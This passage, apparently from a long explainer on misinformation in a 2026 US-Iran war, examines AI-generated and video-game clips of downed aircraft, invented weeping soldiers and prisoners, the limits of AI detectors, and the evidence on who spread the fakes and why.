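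Another AI-generated video of a wrecked plane was originally presented as fiction. In September an X user posted the video, which shows a white US Air Force plane lying in a street among ambulances and fire engines, and claimed that an Iranian hypersonic missile had brought it down in Tel Aviv. The post had 19,000 views. Martínez Martínez traced the clip to an Instagram account that specialises in AI videos of planes. The account had posted it in February, before the war, and described it as an "ultra-realistic" film scene of a fictional cargo plane crashing in a Californian city.

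Details in the video also showed that it was fake. A street sign with lettering that keeps distorting reads "Broadway", but Martínez Martínez found no street of that name in Tel Aviv on Google Maps. People's hands also change shape or vanish. Hive scored the video at 99.7 per cent, but the February upload alone ruled out an attack in September.

### Air combat from video games

The most-viewed aircraft fake was a video game recording that supposedly showed an Iranian missile attacking an American fighter. IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos*, published in the first week of the war, cites a BBC Instagram reel about the clip, which had 70 million views. That is almost nine times the count for the "sunk" carrier post, although the article does not specify whether the 70 million came from one post or many.

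A smaller but better-documented case may be related. On 1 March a Facebook user in the Philippines posted a 32-second video of an American jet twisting away from a missile, with text praising the pilot's skill. That post reached 1.2 million views. Copies posted by two other users added 573,000, and one of those two said the pilot was Israeli.

VERA Files' *Virtual simulation PASSED OFF as ‘footage’ of conflict between US, Iran* (2026) traced the video to Creative Comparison, a YouTube channel that publishes military simulations. The channel had posted it on 28 February as a "high-fidelity simulation" of an F/A-18 Hornet facing a Soviet-designed air defence system. The original began with a cartoonish landscape. Given its subject and timing, the video could be the clip with 70 million views that the BBC described, but other simulations from that week also fit, and neither description is detailed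 enough to confirm a match.

Supporters of the American side shared a clip of their own, in which a damaged US warship shoots down an "Iranian" plane. The footage comes from War Thunder, an online game of military vehicles. PCGamesN's *Viral Iran conflict footage is actually just gameplay from War Thunder* reported 7.3 million views for one X post of 1 March, even though players of the game had recognised the footage and other users had attached Community Notes. The governor of Texas also shared the clip, according to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media as footage*.

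Passing off flight simulator footage as real combat was already common before the 2026 war. During the June 2025 war, a TikTok video supposedly showing an Israeli F-35 being shot down drew 21.1 million views. The BBC identified it as a simulator recording, and TikTok removed it after BBC Verify asked about it.

Many players label their game recordings, but the labels got lost in reposts, as with the AI clips. Players can place the camera close to the jet and keep it steady, so the footage looks like the air combat people know from films.

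### New captions for old clips

On 26 February, two days before the strikes began, an account parodying the US Army posted a video game clip of a dogfight with the words "War started" and claimed that American jets had entered Iran and destroyed several bases. Once the war began, the false post looked like an early report of it. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Fighter Jets Involved In Real Dogfight*, found that the footage had been online since at least May 2025, when people passed it off as a battle between India and Pakistan.

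Besides the AI clips, a simulated video of a missile hitting a jet appeared on a Facebook page devoted to meditation. The caption gave a largely accurate account of an F-35's emergency landing on 19 March, then added that the video matched the reported strike. Thai PBS Verify's *Video showing F-35 shot down by Iran is actually simulated combat footage* (2026) searched for frames from the video with Google Lens and found the simulation, which the YouTube channel MilsimF had uploaded on 8 February 2025.

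The footage's original title described a Russian Su-57 facing Ukrainian missiles, so the caption had changed the aircraft, its nationality and the war. A news agency still picked up the footage as real, according to Thai PBS Verify. If the agency had checked the caption's claim about the landing, it would have found confirmation from CENTCOM, but that would not have shown whether the footage was of that event.

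The IRGC released its own video of the supposed hit, separate from the simulation. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* called it unconfirmed. The landing and later reports of damage make an Iranian hit credible, but they do not authenticate that footage.

The Kuwaiti incident also led to a fake still image, which showed a local man confronting an American pilot who had ejected. *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot* (Christensen, 2026), a Snopes fact check, found SynthID in the image. Christensen acknowledged that someone might have used AI to enhance a real photograph. Snopes treats such pictures as fake too, which is sensible for news photographs because viewers cannot tell which details the software invented.

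Later posts also tied footage to real losses. On 11 May a user of the Chinese platform Weibo posted a 16-second video of an A-10 with a destroyed engine and linked it to the rescue in April. The clip spread quickly as authentic footage and prompted questions about its origin, according to MEAWW's *Did the US release footage of a rescue mission aircraft* (2026). An A-10 had crashed on 3 April after enemy fire hit it, so readers who remembered the news had some reason to believe the post.

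In June, after the United States lost the Apache, X users shared a video of Iranian soldiers firing a shoulder-launched rocket at an American helicopter. The Express Tribune (2026) found a post with 4.9 million views and reported a Hive score of 99.4 per cent. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Moment Iran Shot Down U.S. Apache Helicopter*, reported a score of 100 per cent for what was very probably the same clip. He also pointed out that an Iranian Shahed drone had struck the real helicopter.

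### The F-15 clip of 3 April

On 3 April an X account called GBX_Press said the IRGC had shot down an American F-15 on Qeshm Island, in the Strait of Hormuz. The attached video shows a fighter failing to escape a missile, then its pilot parachuting down. The post quickly drew tens of thousands of interactions, and the clip spread on Facebook in other languages.

The caption was close enough to real news to mislead people. *F-15E Down In Iran, Rescue Operation Ongoing (Updated)* (Newdick, Rogoway and Altman, 2026) reports that the IRGC had claimed to have shot down an F-15 over Qeshm and had released its own infrared video. That video shows a jet manoeuvring and dropping flares, but no missile hitting it. CENTCOM quickly rejected the claim. Within hours, pictures of F-15E wreckage appeared and American media were reporting a real loss over the Iranian mainland. Someone who saw the denial and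 then the confirmed loss could easily have concluded that the Americans had lied about Qeshm and that the captioned video proved it.

AFP's *Clip shows video game simulation, not US warplane downed in Iran* (2026) used a reverse image search to trace the clip to an Instagram post of 28 February by a "gaming video creator", who stated in their profile that all the scenes came from a digital flight simulator. A keyword search then found an earlier version by the YouTube channel IgniteFluxYT, which describes its content as military simulation gameplay. The channel called the clip a simulation in the caption, which included the tag "flightsim", and identified the jet as an F/A-18 Hornet in the title.

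The aircraft in the clip matches that title. Payne (2026), in *Fake Video Does NOT Show Actual Images of Iran Shooting Down U.S*, pointed out that an F-15's two tail fins stand straight up, while an F/A-18's lean outwards, as they do in the clip. AFP also thought the trees looked artificial. Gizmodo (2026) noticed an off-screen voice shouting "target hit!" in an unconvincing tone and suggested that the game was one of the Arma series. Another Arma game may have produced the "sunk" carrier video. Payne named Arma 3 and DCS World, a flight simulator, as possibilities. No one identified the exact game, but this does not affect the verdict.

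Payne had separately found the clip in a Facebook post from 5 March, which proved that it did not show the jet lost over Iran on 3 April. Based on that date alone, it could still have been real footage, wrongly captioned, of one of the three F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March. The copies from 28 February rule that out too, because no American fighter had yet come down in the war.

The date of the first upload is also useful because compression, cropping and a new soundtrack can't change it, though they can hide an artefact or mislead a detector. The date can't establish how the video was made, so the evidence for that is the channels' own descriptions, the matching aircraft type and the game-like voices.

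Payne ran the same clip through Hive Moderation, which rated it 88.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated. In the same article, he wrote that the footage appeared to come from a military simulation game, but he did not explain the conflict. A reader who saw only the score would have correctly concluded that the video was not real but misunderstood where it came from.

The most likely explanation is that a game recording is neither camera footage nor AI-generated video, the two kinds of material the detector is supposed to separate. A game engine calculates each frame from three-dimensional models, textures and rules for light and smoke. The resulting footage can have the same clean surfaces and simplified explosions as AI video, so a detector may well misclassify it as AI. Hive did not publish its reasons for this result, and one of the channels could in principle have touched up its footage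 with AI, though nobody reported any evidence of that.

Hive gave most of the AI-generated aircraft 99 per cent or more, but it gave the AI-generated night barrage over Israel only 67.7 per cent. A lower score, such as 88.5 per cent, is therefore not a reliable warning sign, because it can mean a game, a poor copy of an AI video or something else.

### Parachutes, rescue photographs and disputed footage

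Fakers exploited the search for the F-15E's crew, while one man was missing and no official pictures were available. On 3 April a TikTok user posted a video of two people parachuting to the ground, with a caption about an emergency rescue in Iran. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Video Shows Crewmembers Parachuting After Ejecting From U.S. F-15 Fighter Jet*, reported a Hive AI-detection score of 99.9 per cent and noted that American forces had recovered only one of the two crew members by that afternoon.

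The second point is not evidence against the video, because both crew members had ejected and a genuine recording could have shown two parachutes however many people the Americans had found. Thompson did not list any visual errors or find an earlier copy, so the detector's score is the only published evidence that the clip was AI-generated. A score that high makes a fake very likely, but given the GBX_Press case, it is weak evidence of how the clip was made.

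The same day, another X user claimed that a pro-Iranian group had captured the American pilot. The attached video, pixelated and filmed from a distance, shows a person with raised arms in a green field. Gizmodo cites Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who identified the video as real footage from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A longer version had been on Reddit for eight months.

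After the second rescue, people shared pictures celebrating it. One shows a smiling man in combat uniform holding an American flag, surrounded by other service members inside what looks like a military plane. John Bolaris, an estate agent and television weatherman, posted it on X, where his post had more than 791,000 views. Texas governor Greg Abbott and Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, also shared the picture and then deleted their posts.

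Briceño (2026) reported in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren’t real*, a PolitiFact check of 6 April, that the US government had not released any photographs of the rescues. Two researchers at Northwestern University told her that a picture supposedly showing a rescued colonel was probably AI-generated. One man's flag patch sits at an odd angle on his sleeve, and another man's is on his chest, which is not the position set by army rules. The stripes on the large flag do not fold as cloth would, and the supposed colonel appears to have an extra finger.

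Hive attributed this picture to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. It rated a second one, said to show the pilot's rescue, 99.9 per cent likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content and attributed it to Stable Diffusion XL. One X user's copy of the colonel's picture carried a "Made with AI" label. People shared these fakes, which flattered the American side, to celebrate a rescue that had taken place.

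The pictures from Iranian state media were harder to judge. A military spokesman said a new air defence system had shot down an F-35 over central Iran, but the published photographs clearly showed the wreckage of an F-15E, a larger, two-seat aircraft. Newdick and colleagues matched the red band on a tail fin to the 494th Fighter Squadron, based at RAF Lakenheath in England, which had jets in the region. CNN found that an ejection seat in another picture was consistent with an F-15E.

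Those matches did not prove that the wreck was new, because at least one of the jets lost over Kuwait came from the same base. Newdick and colleagues thought the images appeared genuine, but could not rule out that they showed the Kuwait wreckage or had been manipulated. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nobody could authenticate them immediately. American officials later confirmed the loss of an F-15E over Iran, which made the photographs much more believable and cast serious doubt on Iran's claim about an F-35.

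Iranian state media had also aired footage of an aircraft being struck. Some anonymous researchers said it was AI-generated, but Gizmodo could not verify this. The American confirmation does not show whether the footage was real, since Iran could have shot down a jet and still broadcast a fake video of the hit.

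## Weeping Israeli soldiers and other invented troops

Some of the war's fake videos showed soldiers in distress. A video of Israeli soldiers weeping behind a wall drew more than 1.6 million views on X in March 2026, and a single X post of one showing a crying American woman in uniform drew 4.4 million in April. Other clips showed American and Israeli prisoners whom Iran is not known to have taken. Nearly all of these videos were AI-generated, but one clip of a distressed Israeli soldier came from an Egyptian television series.

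### The soldiers behind the wall

The German public broadcaster ZDF found that the video of the weeping Israelis was AI-generated. *Concerns rise as AI blurs line between real, fake content*, Chu's Xinhua analysis of 19 March, summarises the findings. A soldier wears a patch with the Israeli flag in one scene, but the patch is missing in another, and the text on it is nonsense.

The missing patch alone would not be enough to show that the video is AI-generated, because people filming actors in costume could have made the same mistake if the two scenes are separate shots. Meaningless lettering is stronger evidence of AI generation, although real lettering can be hard to read in a blurred copy.

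Commenters on the post also noticed problems with the uniforms, firearms and sound effects. Chu did not explain what the problems were, so these objections are hard to assess. They still show that some of the 1.6 million views came from people who did not believe the video.

ZDF had itself used AI-generated footage in a report on an American immigration operation. The watermark of OpenAI's Sora was visible in the corner. In February the broadcaster recalled its New York correspondent, whom it later dismissed, over the report.

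On 23 March the Indian site NewsMeter published a separate check of a video of crying Israeli soldiers. *Israeli soldiers cry on battlefield amid Iranian strikes* (Naik, 2026) describes a group of men trembling inside what looks like a high-rise building, as if missiles were landing nearby. People sharing the video mocked the soldiers, and one X user joked that this was how Israeli forces behaved when they had to fight men instead of women and children.

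Naik also saw a flag patch that is present in one frame and missing from another. The fingers of the soldier holding a gun seem to merge or distort, and the crying looks repetitive. Three detectors in DeepFake-O-Meter gave the video a high probability of being synthetic, but Naik did not report the other detectors' results.

This is probably the video that ZDF examined. Both clips were on X in the same month and show several Israeli soldiers in tears, and the patch disappears in each. But a vanishing patch is a common error, and Naik mentioned neither ZDF nor a wall. The view count from Chu's article therefore applies only to the clip with the wall.

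### Why a crying soldier is hard to refute

People could check whether the Burj Khalifa was burning by finding a current photograph or asking somebody in Dubai, but the footage of weeping soldiers can't be checked that way. Neither Chu nor Naik mentioned a unit, street, date or name that a reporter could look up. Some Israeli soldiers surely did cry during the war, so a denial from the army or a picture of cheerful troops would prove nothing about the soldiers in the footage.

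Even a little more detail in a video can help fact-checkers. PolitiFact checked a video of a small boy crying over the flag-draped coffin of an American killed in the war. By then the US military had returned the remains of seven of its 13 dead. According to news reports, at least three of the seven had children, but none had a toddler. PolitiFact could check this only because the dead were few and their names were public.

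When a fake video uses a real person's face, fact-checkers can also try to contact that person. While investigating AI videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers, DW contacted two Russians whose faces appeared to have served as models. One replied that somebody had made all of the videos with AI and without his consent. The other had not answered when DW published its article.

The remaining ways to check the video are to look for errors in the picture and to search for an earlier upload. Neither Chu nor Naik reported an original, an AI label or a statement from the maker, so the evidence that the video of weeping Israeli soldiers is fake is less complete than the evidence against the daytime Tel Aviv clip, which went online with an AI notice. The evidence is still good, because one man's fingers melt into his rifle, which would not happen in real footage.

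Some false videos of this kind are not AI-generated. Users on X and Facebook shared a clip thousands of times that seemed to show an Israeli soldier killing herself after denouncing the army's atrocities. Full Fact's *Video of Israeli soldier taking her own life is from TV series* identified it as a scene from *Sohab Al-Ard*, an Egyptian series set in Gaza and released in 2026. The woman was an actress filmed with a real camera, so checking for AI errors such as merging fingers would not have exposed the clip as false.

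### The pleading soldier of June 2025

An AI-generated video of a weeping Israeli soldier had already circulated on social media during the twelve-day war. The soldier looks into the camera and begs Iran to stop its attacks, saying that half of Israel is gone and "We surrender". Injured soldiers lie in the rubble behind him, according to Alt News' *Viral video of Israeli soldier pleading Iran for mercy is AI-generated*.

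Facebook users in the Philippines posted the clip on 16 and 17 June 2025, and one called the sight pitiful. VERA Files' *Video of Israeli soldier surrendering to Iran FAKE* (2025) counted about 52,700 reactions and 14,200 shares across several users' posts.

This soldier was much easier to expose because he announced that Israel was surrendering, and reporters could check that no official source had said so. VERA Files also traced the video to earlier copies from a YouTube channel called Our.thoughts and a TikTok user called Jax Teller Motivation. The uncropped video has a watermark in the bottom right corner with the name of Google's generator, Veo, but some reposters had cropped it out.

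Newschecker's *Viral video claiming to show Israeli soldier begging Iran for mercy* pointed to the same watermark. Hive Moderation gave the clip an AI-detection score of 100 per cent in VERA Files' test and 88 per cent in Newschecker's, but the difference hardly matters because the watermark names the AI tool used to make the video.

A larger wave followed in the Russia-Ukraine war. From November 2025, as Russian troops besieged Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated images and videos showed Ukrainian soldiers crying or laying down their arms. An investigation by AFP's German-language team for the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory (GADMO) described them as a propaganda campaign. Euronews (2026) reported findings by the detection company Sensity that pro-Russian military bloggers and pro-Kremlin sites picked up such stories once they were circulating on social media. On 29 September 2026,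 Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) covered one such video that users were sharing again.

### A cracked phone and a changing flag

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, an Instagram user posted a video of an American soldier sobbing over a phone, its screen too shattered for him to see his daughter's face. The Indonesian caption opens with a place and date, like a news report, and mentions "the humanity behind the military uniform". In *Video Does NOT Show American Soldier Named 'Bishop' Crying After Attack*, Payne (2026) found that the user's page was known for posting fake videos.

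On X, the story became more violent. One user wrote that American soldiers were screaming for help after Iranian missiles hit them. Another described an Iranian attack on "the US military base in Tehran", where the United States has no base.

Four fact-checking teams very probably examined this same clip. Three described a crying American with a broken phone, and the fourth, NewsMeter, described one who holds a phone and says he can't see his daughter anymore. Payne noticed that the tears seem to come from the man's chin and that the phone is unusually large. Adhikari (2026), in *US soldier crying on battlefield, Riyadh US embassy destroyed*, saw fingers merging into the phone. Das (2026), in *AI Video Shared As US Soldier Crying After Iran Missile Attack*, found a distorted American flag patch. The Quint noted that the man has a flag on both arms, whereas the US Army wears it only on the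 right. The extra flag could be a costume mistake in a staged video, so the misplaced tears are stronger evidence that the clip is AI-generated.

The detectors gave different results for the clip. Hive gave Payne a score of 83.4 per cent. It gave Adhikari only 33.1 per cent for the whole video, but 83.3 per cent confidence that a small portion was AI-generated. Payne's score may reflect that portion alone, since the two higher figures are nearly identical. Five of DeepFake-O-Meter's detectors gave The Quint results of about 90 per cent or more. Das also tested the voice with Hiya, a tool for detecting synthetic speech, which scored it 8 out of 100 for authenticity.

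Payne also quoted an analysis by Gemini, which should not be treated as evidence. The video shows a man crying over his phone, but the analysis described the scene as "likely a landscape or a stylized character", so Gemini had evidently not processed the video.

The video of the crying American woman appeared on X in early April. It shows smoke and a stalled vehicle behind her. *Does this video show a US soldier crying* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that accounts focused on the war shared the clip, which also reached Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. One post had 4.4 million views, nearly three times as many as the clip of weeping Israeli soldiers covered by ZDF.

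An X user who shared the video on 4 April wrote a caption in which the woman says she is tired, did not choose the war and wants peace. In the words Tuquero quoted from the video itself, she instead says that she misses her home and family, then adds, "But I'm still here, serving my country." Someone may have made the clip to win sympathy for American troops, and others then used it as evidence that those troops wanted to give up.

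Tuquero compared frames from the video and found that the stars on the woman's flag patches change in shape, number and direction, and that what look like moles on her neck disappear and come back. Heavy compression might briefly hide a mole, but it should not rotate the stars. Tuquero did not report a detector score or an original upload, so the verdict depends on these errors, which anyone can check by pausing the video.

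### Prisoners Iran did not have

In early March Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, wrote on X that he had heard that several American soldiers had been taken prisoner. He accused the United States of pretending that they had died in action. US Navy Captain Tim Hawkins replied that Iran was doing everything it could to "peddle lies and deceive". Larijani's claim was hard to disprove to people who believed it, because they could see each announced death as a possible cover-up.

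Pictures of supposed prisoners soon circulated. A post of 8 March claimed that Iran had captured 173 members of Delta Force, an American special forces unit, after a failed operation in Tehran. Tereszcuk (2026), in *173 American Delta Force Soldiers Were NOT Captured In Iran*, found Gemini's visible watermark on a picture of captives marching with their hands behind their backs. A second picture, of soldiers parachuting near helicopters, scored 100 per cent for AI-generated content. Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* examined three pictures shared with a similar claim and found Gemini's diamond watermark on uncropped versions. The three pictures show masked soldiers escorting prisoners, and prisoners kneeling near Iranian flags and a portrait of Ali Khamenei.

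On 10 March, the X account @lran_prees, spelled with a lowercase L instead of the I in "Iran", posted a video with much the same staging. American soldiers kneel before Iranian flags and a portrait of Khamenei, then the video cuts to Donald Trump in the Oval Office with people praying around him. Somebody had added chanting and a laughing emoji. The maker could have animated one of the still pictures, though nobody has shown this. Dale also mentioned a fake video of American special forces held at gunpoint, which may be this one, and another of an American convoy inside Iran.

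*Video Does NOT Show U.S. Troops Captured In Iran* (Payne, 2026) reported a SynthID watermark in the scenes with the soldiers. Hive gave the whole video a combined score of 41.4 per cent and classed it as likely not AI-generated. The video's real footage of Trump probably lowered the score.

NewsMeter got higher scores, 94.4 per cent from Hive and 84 per cent from Sightengine. Sharon (2026), in *Iran captures US soldiers*, also noticed a man who suddenly appears and an Iranian flag that fades away. Sharon matched the prayer scene to a video that Reuters dated to 5 March 2026, while Payne had got a date of March 2025 from Gemini. Sharon's date is better supported, because a White House aide posted a video of the same meeting on 6 March.

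Another group of supposed prisoners of Iran appears in a 16-second clip of men in uniform squatting or sitting on a sandy coast with their hands tied behind them. On 29 March an X user presented them as Israelis in a post that gained more than 15,000 likes within three days. Another post, with over 6,000 likes, described them as 43 Americans captured in the Strait of Hormuz, although they clearly wear Israeli flags on their left arms.

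Annie Lab's *Video showing Iran’s capture of US and Israeli soldiers is AI-generated* traced the clip to a Facebook account through a watermark with the name "Nanang Kocim". The account had posted it on 28 March with an AI label and an Indonesian caption saying that the men would be thrown into the sea. The hashtags included "#usa", so the confusion over the prisoners' nationality began with the original post. That post had more than 43,000 likes, far more than either copy on X. The creator did not reply to Annie Lab's questions.

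The label did not show whether AI had made the whole video or only altered part of it. *Iran captures 43 US soldiers* (Adhikari, 2026) provided better evidence on that point, because Google's checker found SynthID in both the picture and the sound. The guards' rifles also change shape and merge into their bodies. Hive gave the clip a score of only 62.4 per cent. Annie Lab noted that nobody had confirmed that Iran had captured any American or Israeli soldier.

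Fake images also showed Iranian prisoners. Misbar's *Video Does Not Show IRGC Officers Surrendering to U.S. and Israeli Forces* (2026) described a picture of an IRGC officer supposedly surrendering to American forces. SynthID showed that this picture, too, was made with a Google tool.

### Soldiers who asked for followers

Many of the invented American soldiers appeared on accounts that seemed to support the troops. In *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) examined at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube whose fake military videos had drawn 29.6 million views. The accounts had more than 174,000 followers in total.

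An earlier version of Tuquero (2026) put the views at 24.9 million. The highest account average hardly changed, from 465,127 views to 466,192, so a correction to the total seems more likely than a sudden rise in viewing. The lowest average was 628. If these are averages per video, the top account's average video drew more views than all 11 accounts had followers combined, so most of its viewers probably didn't follow the account.

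Each account tended to repeat one background and one script. Some showed young women in uniform, sometimes with muddy or scratched faces, addressing their parents. Others showed men holding photographs and saying goodbye to their partners. In a TikTok video with more than 764,000 views, a man weeps for a "brother" whose flag-draped coffin is behind him. Thirteen American service members had died by 15 April, so viewers had real losses in mind.

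The characters often asked for follows, likes or shop visits. A woman in snow and ice tells her parents that she is holding her ground for the American people, then asks whether she has earned "your follow and your thumbs up yet". Another says on 12 April that it is almost Christmas and asks her father to tap the red plus sign on her profile. A man keeps crying while he promotes a shop link, although his profile did not contain one.

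Followers can be valuable to these accounts. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, said such accounts may build an audience with emotional posts and later add links to anything from clothing to intimate content. "Jessica Foster", an AI-generated servicewoman with a million Instagram followers, linked to a page selling fetish material. Brave Marine, a Facebook page with 31,000 followers, linked to a site listing maritime jobs. A phone number in that site's registration had appeared in earlier fraud campaigns.

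These cases do not show what all 11 accounts were for. Many did not appear to seek money, and Facebook said the pages Tuquero had asked about were not earning any through its own programmes. Some may have been building an audience for later, or their owners may have liked the attention. By 15 April, the accounts Tuquero had raised with the platforms were no longer available.

Errors in the uniforms showed that many of the soldiers were fake. The woman waiting for Christmas has a gibberish name on her chest and three full stops in "U.S." Gregory Daddis, a historian at Texas A&M University who served in the army for 26 years, pointed out that the rank badge belongs on a patch in the middle of the chest, but several characters wear it to one side or not at all. He was also suspicious of the women's perfect eyebrows. Some clips still had a Veo watermark.

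A few of the videos carried an AI label, but commenters still did not seem to realise that the soldiers were fake. Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* reported in March that such clips had also reached the families of deployed troops. News4JAX's *If you know anyone serving in the military, read this* (2026) attributed some of them to scammers, including videos of service members holding wallet-sized photographs of a "dead" friend. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, told Tuquero that the fakes added to families' fears. They also made it harder for relatives to trust social media, where the armed forces and support groups publish real information.

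## Who spread the videos, who earned from them and what the platforms did

The owners of the crying-soldier accounts seem to have been more interested in gaining followers than in helping either side win. People with a stake in the answer gave conflicting explanations for the fakes as a whole. On 3 March Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were seeking payments from X. President Trump blamed Iran. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, reported a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign run through fake accounts. Each explanation fits some of the videos, but nobody has published enough evidence to show that any of them fits all.

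### Trump's accusations against Iran

On 15 March Trump said that Iran was using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and gave three examples, but at least one of the events he dismissed as fake was real, and probably two were. Reuters checked his claims, The Express Tribune reported. He was right that the successful attack on the USS Abraham Lincoln was invented, though nobody has traced the viral videos of it to the Iranian state. He also said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified footage from the Iraqi port of Basra in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appear to attack two fuel tankers, killing at least one crew member. He called pictures of 250,000 people at a rally for Mojtaba Khamenei "totally AI-generated" and said the rally never took place. Reuters found no Western report with that number, but many news organisations had published photographs of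 crowds in Tehran after Khamenei became leader.

Trump's complaint about Iranian fakes was also part of a quarrel with the American press. He accused Western media of "close coordination" with Iran, without offering evidence, and said that publications which spread the carrier story should face treason charges. Few Western outlets had picked up Iran's claim. The day before, Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that licenses American broadcasters, had threatened the licences of broadcasters that did not "correct course" in covering the war.

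Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 19 March that Iran made fake images to lie to its own people. Iran's internet shutdown makes that claim doubtful. Myers, Hsu and Thompson (2026) concluded from the shutdown that the intended audience was abroad, in *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*. State television could still reach Iranians, but a TikTok clip in English or Spanish would have reached very few of them.

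Asked about the accusations, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Tuquero (2026) that Iran's covert propaganda was biased but "rarely wholly invented". The Trump administration had closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center and an FBI task force on foreign influence, which Brooking said left the United States effectively blind to the threat. Those offices might have been able to identify which of the videos came from Iran.

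### What Cyabra counted

Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of accounts on TikTok, Facebook, X and Instagram drew 145 million views between 28 February and 7 March. TikTok accounted for 72 per cent of the views, or about 105 million, Facebook for 18 per cent, X for just under 10 per cent and Instagram for almost none. News reports, including Benson and Novoselsky's *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images* (2026), often attributed all 145 million views to mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts and to the first two weeks of the war.

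Cyabra classed 19 per cent of the accounts involved as fake and credited their content with 18 million "potential views", about an eighth of the total of over 145 million. Nearly all the rest must have come from accounts that the company did not consider fake. Its figures therefore do not support its conclusion that a campaign of tens of thousands of fake accounts generated that total.

The number of accounts is also puzzling. If tens of thousands of fake accounts made up 19 per cent of the total, there were more than 50,000 accounts, but Cyabra counted only about 37,000 posts. Many of the accounts must have shared or commented on other people's posts rather than posting their own.

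Reports on the war often say that most of the AI content favoured Iran, and some credit the finding to The New York Times. The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's investigation attributes it to Cyabra, so the Times and Cyabra should not count as independent sources. Cyabra's March figures cannot show what share favoured Iran, because the company counted posts that promoted Iran's version of the war and gave no total for the other side. The finding is still plausible, since the fake videos of the burning carrier, the ruins of Tel Aviv and the captured Americans all made Iran look stronger than it was.

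Cyabra cites identical videos and captions, recurring hashtags such as #standwithiran, and bursts of posting as evidence of coordination. On 5 March it counted 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC and 1,191 at 11:00, five or six times the average of about 190 an hour for 37,000 posts over the eight days. Automation could explain these bursts, but so could breaking news, and Cyabra did not report how it had ruled that out. Identical videos are even weaker evidence, because many people repost any popular clip.

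The evidence for an Iranian origin is weaker. Cyabra noted that the posts portrayed Iran as the dominant power and used the hashtag #israelterroriststate, as Iran-linked campaigns had done after Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. But any supporter of Iran would be likely to say that it is winning, and could use the same hashtag.

One TikTok account that Cyabra called a "key leader" had 3.3 million views, 2.9 million of them from a single video. Its profile listed Los Angeles as its location, but Cyabra placed it in Iran without explaining how. The account had been dormant for months before the war, and some of its captions seemed to include the prompts for the videos, as did the caption of the ten-second Tel Aviv clip. This looks more like the work of a hurried creator than of a careful intelligence service, though it could be either. Cyabra also used videos from an account called "aitrendfun"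 as examples.

A second investigation, Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026), covered the period up to 23 March. It found 47 fake accounts whose videos of military funerals, American soldiers in distress and children grieving for a parent had more than 40 million views in total. One account received 17 million of those views. Cyabra called it a "sleeper" because it had built a following with harmless videos before the war and then abruptly changed what it posted. Another account posted seven videos within a minute, apparently all generated from one prompt.

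PolitiFact had found very similar videos on accounts that asked for follows and promoted shops. Someone who makes a living from attention would also switch from funny clips to videos of crying soldiers once a war began, so the switch is equally good evidence of a commercial motive and a propaganda one.

### A pro-Iranian message without an Iranian maker

There is firmer evidence that Iran ran some of the accounts. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that the IRGC controlled, according to Myers and colleagues. The accounts posed as Spanish speakers in places such as Texas and Venezuela, or as people in England, Scotland and Ireland. They had built followings by posting about immigration and Scottish independence, then turned to the war after 28 February. The British and Irish personas shared fabricated images and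 videos, according to *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms as Iran-Linked Networks Amplify Disinformation*, Particle News' digest of other outlets' reporting.

These 62 accounts show that Iran used covert networks to spread fakes, but they are far fewer than tens of thousands. Meta announced in March that it had removed another Iran-linked operation, which had 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. It said it had not seen new campaigns connected with the war, though such operations usually take time to set up.

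A pro-Iranian message is weak evidence of who posted it, as a Facebook page from the June 2025 war shows. The page was presented as a news source and had 161,000 followers. Its AI-generated video of ruined buildings, with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the poster was in the Philippines, and the page was eligible for Meta's Stars programme, through which viewers pay creators. The video seems to have come from TikTok, so whoever ran the page probably hadn't made it.

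EDMO found a similar case in the same war. Users presented an AI-generated crater as the result of an Iranian strike on Israel, but it came from an art account that had posted it before the fighting started. In 2026, the carrier fire by Nakroos and the prisoners on the beach also came from creators with no known connection to Tehran.

Analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, described a chain in which Iranian state television airs a misleading report, influencers turn it into AI-generated videos, and accounts linked to Russia and China spread them. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology at the human rights organisation Witness, told Tuquero it was hard to know why accounts used AI to spread the Iranian government's claims. The people behind them might be sincere sympathisers or contractors. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think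 tank, had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims, some apparently for money.

Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University in Qatar, described anonymous accounts that had often changed names several times and tended to belong to either state-backed actors or people seeking a profit (Ward, 2026, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran*).

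The same video can make money for its creator and serve as Iranian propaganda. Creators who earn by the view have an incentive to give a large, angry audience what it wants, and opposition to the war was widespread outside the United States and Israel. State media can then republish the videos for free. In 2025 the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and quickly deleted it. To show that a particular video was an Iranian operation, investigators need evidence beyond its content that links the account's owner to the Iranian state, such as a payment, a shared login or a confession.

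### What a viral video earned on X

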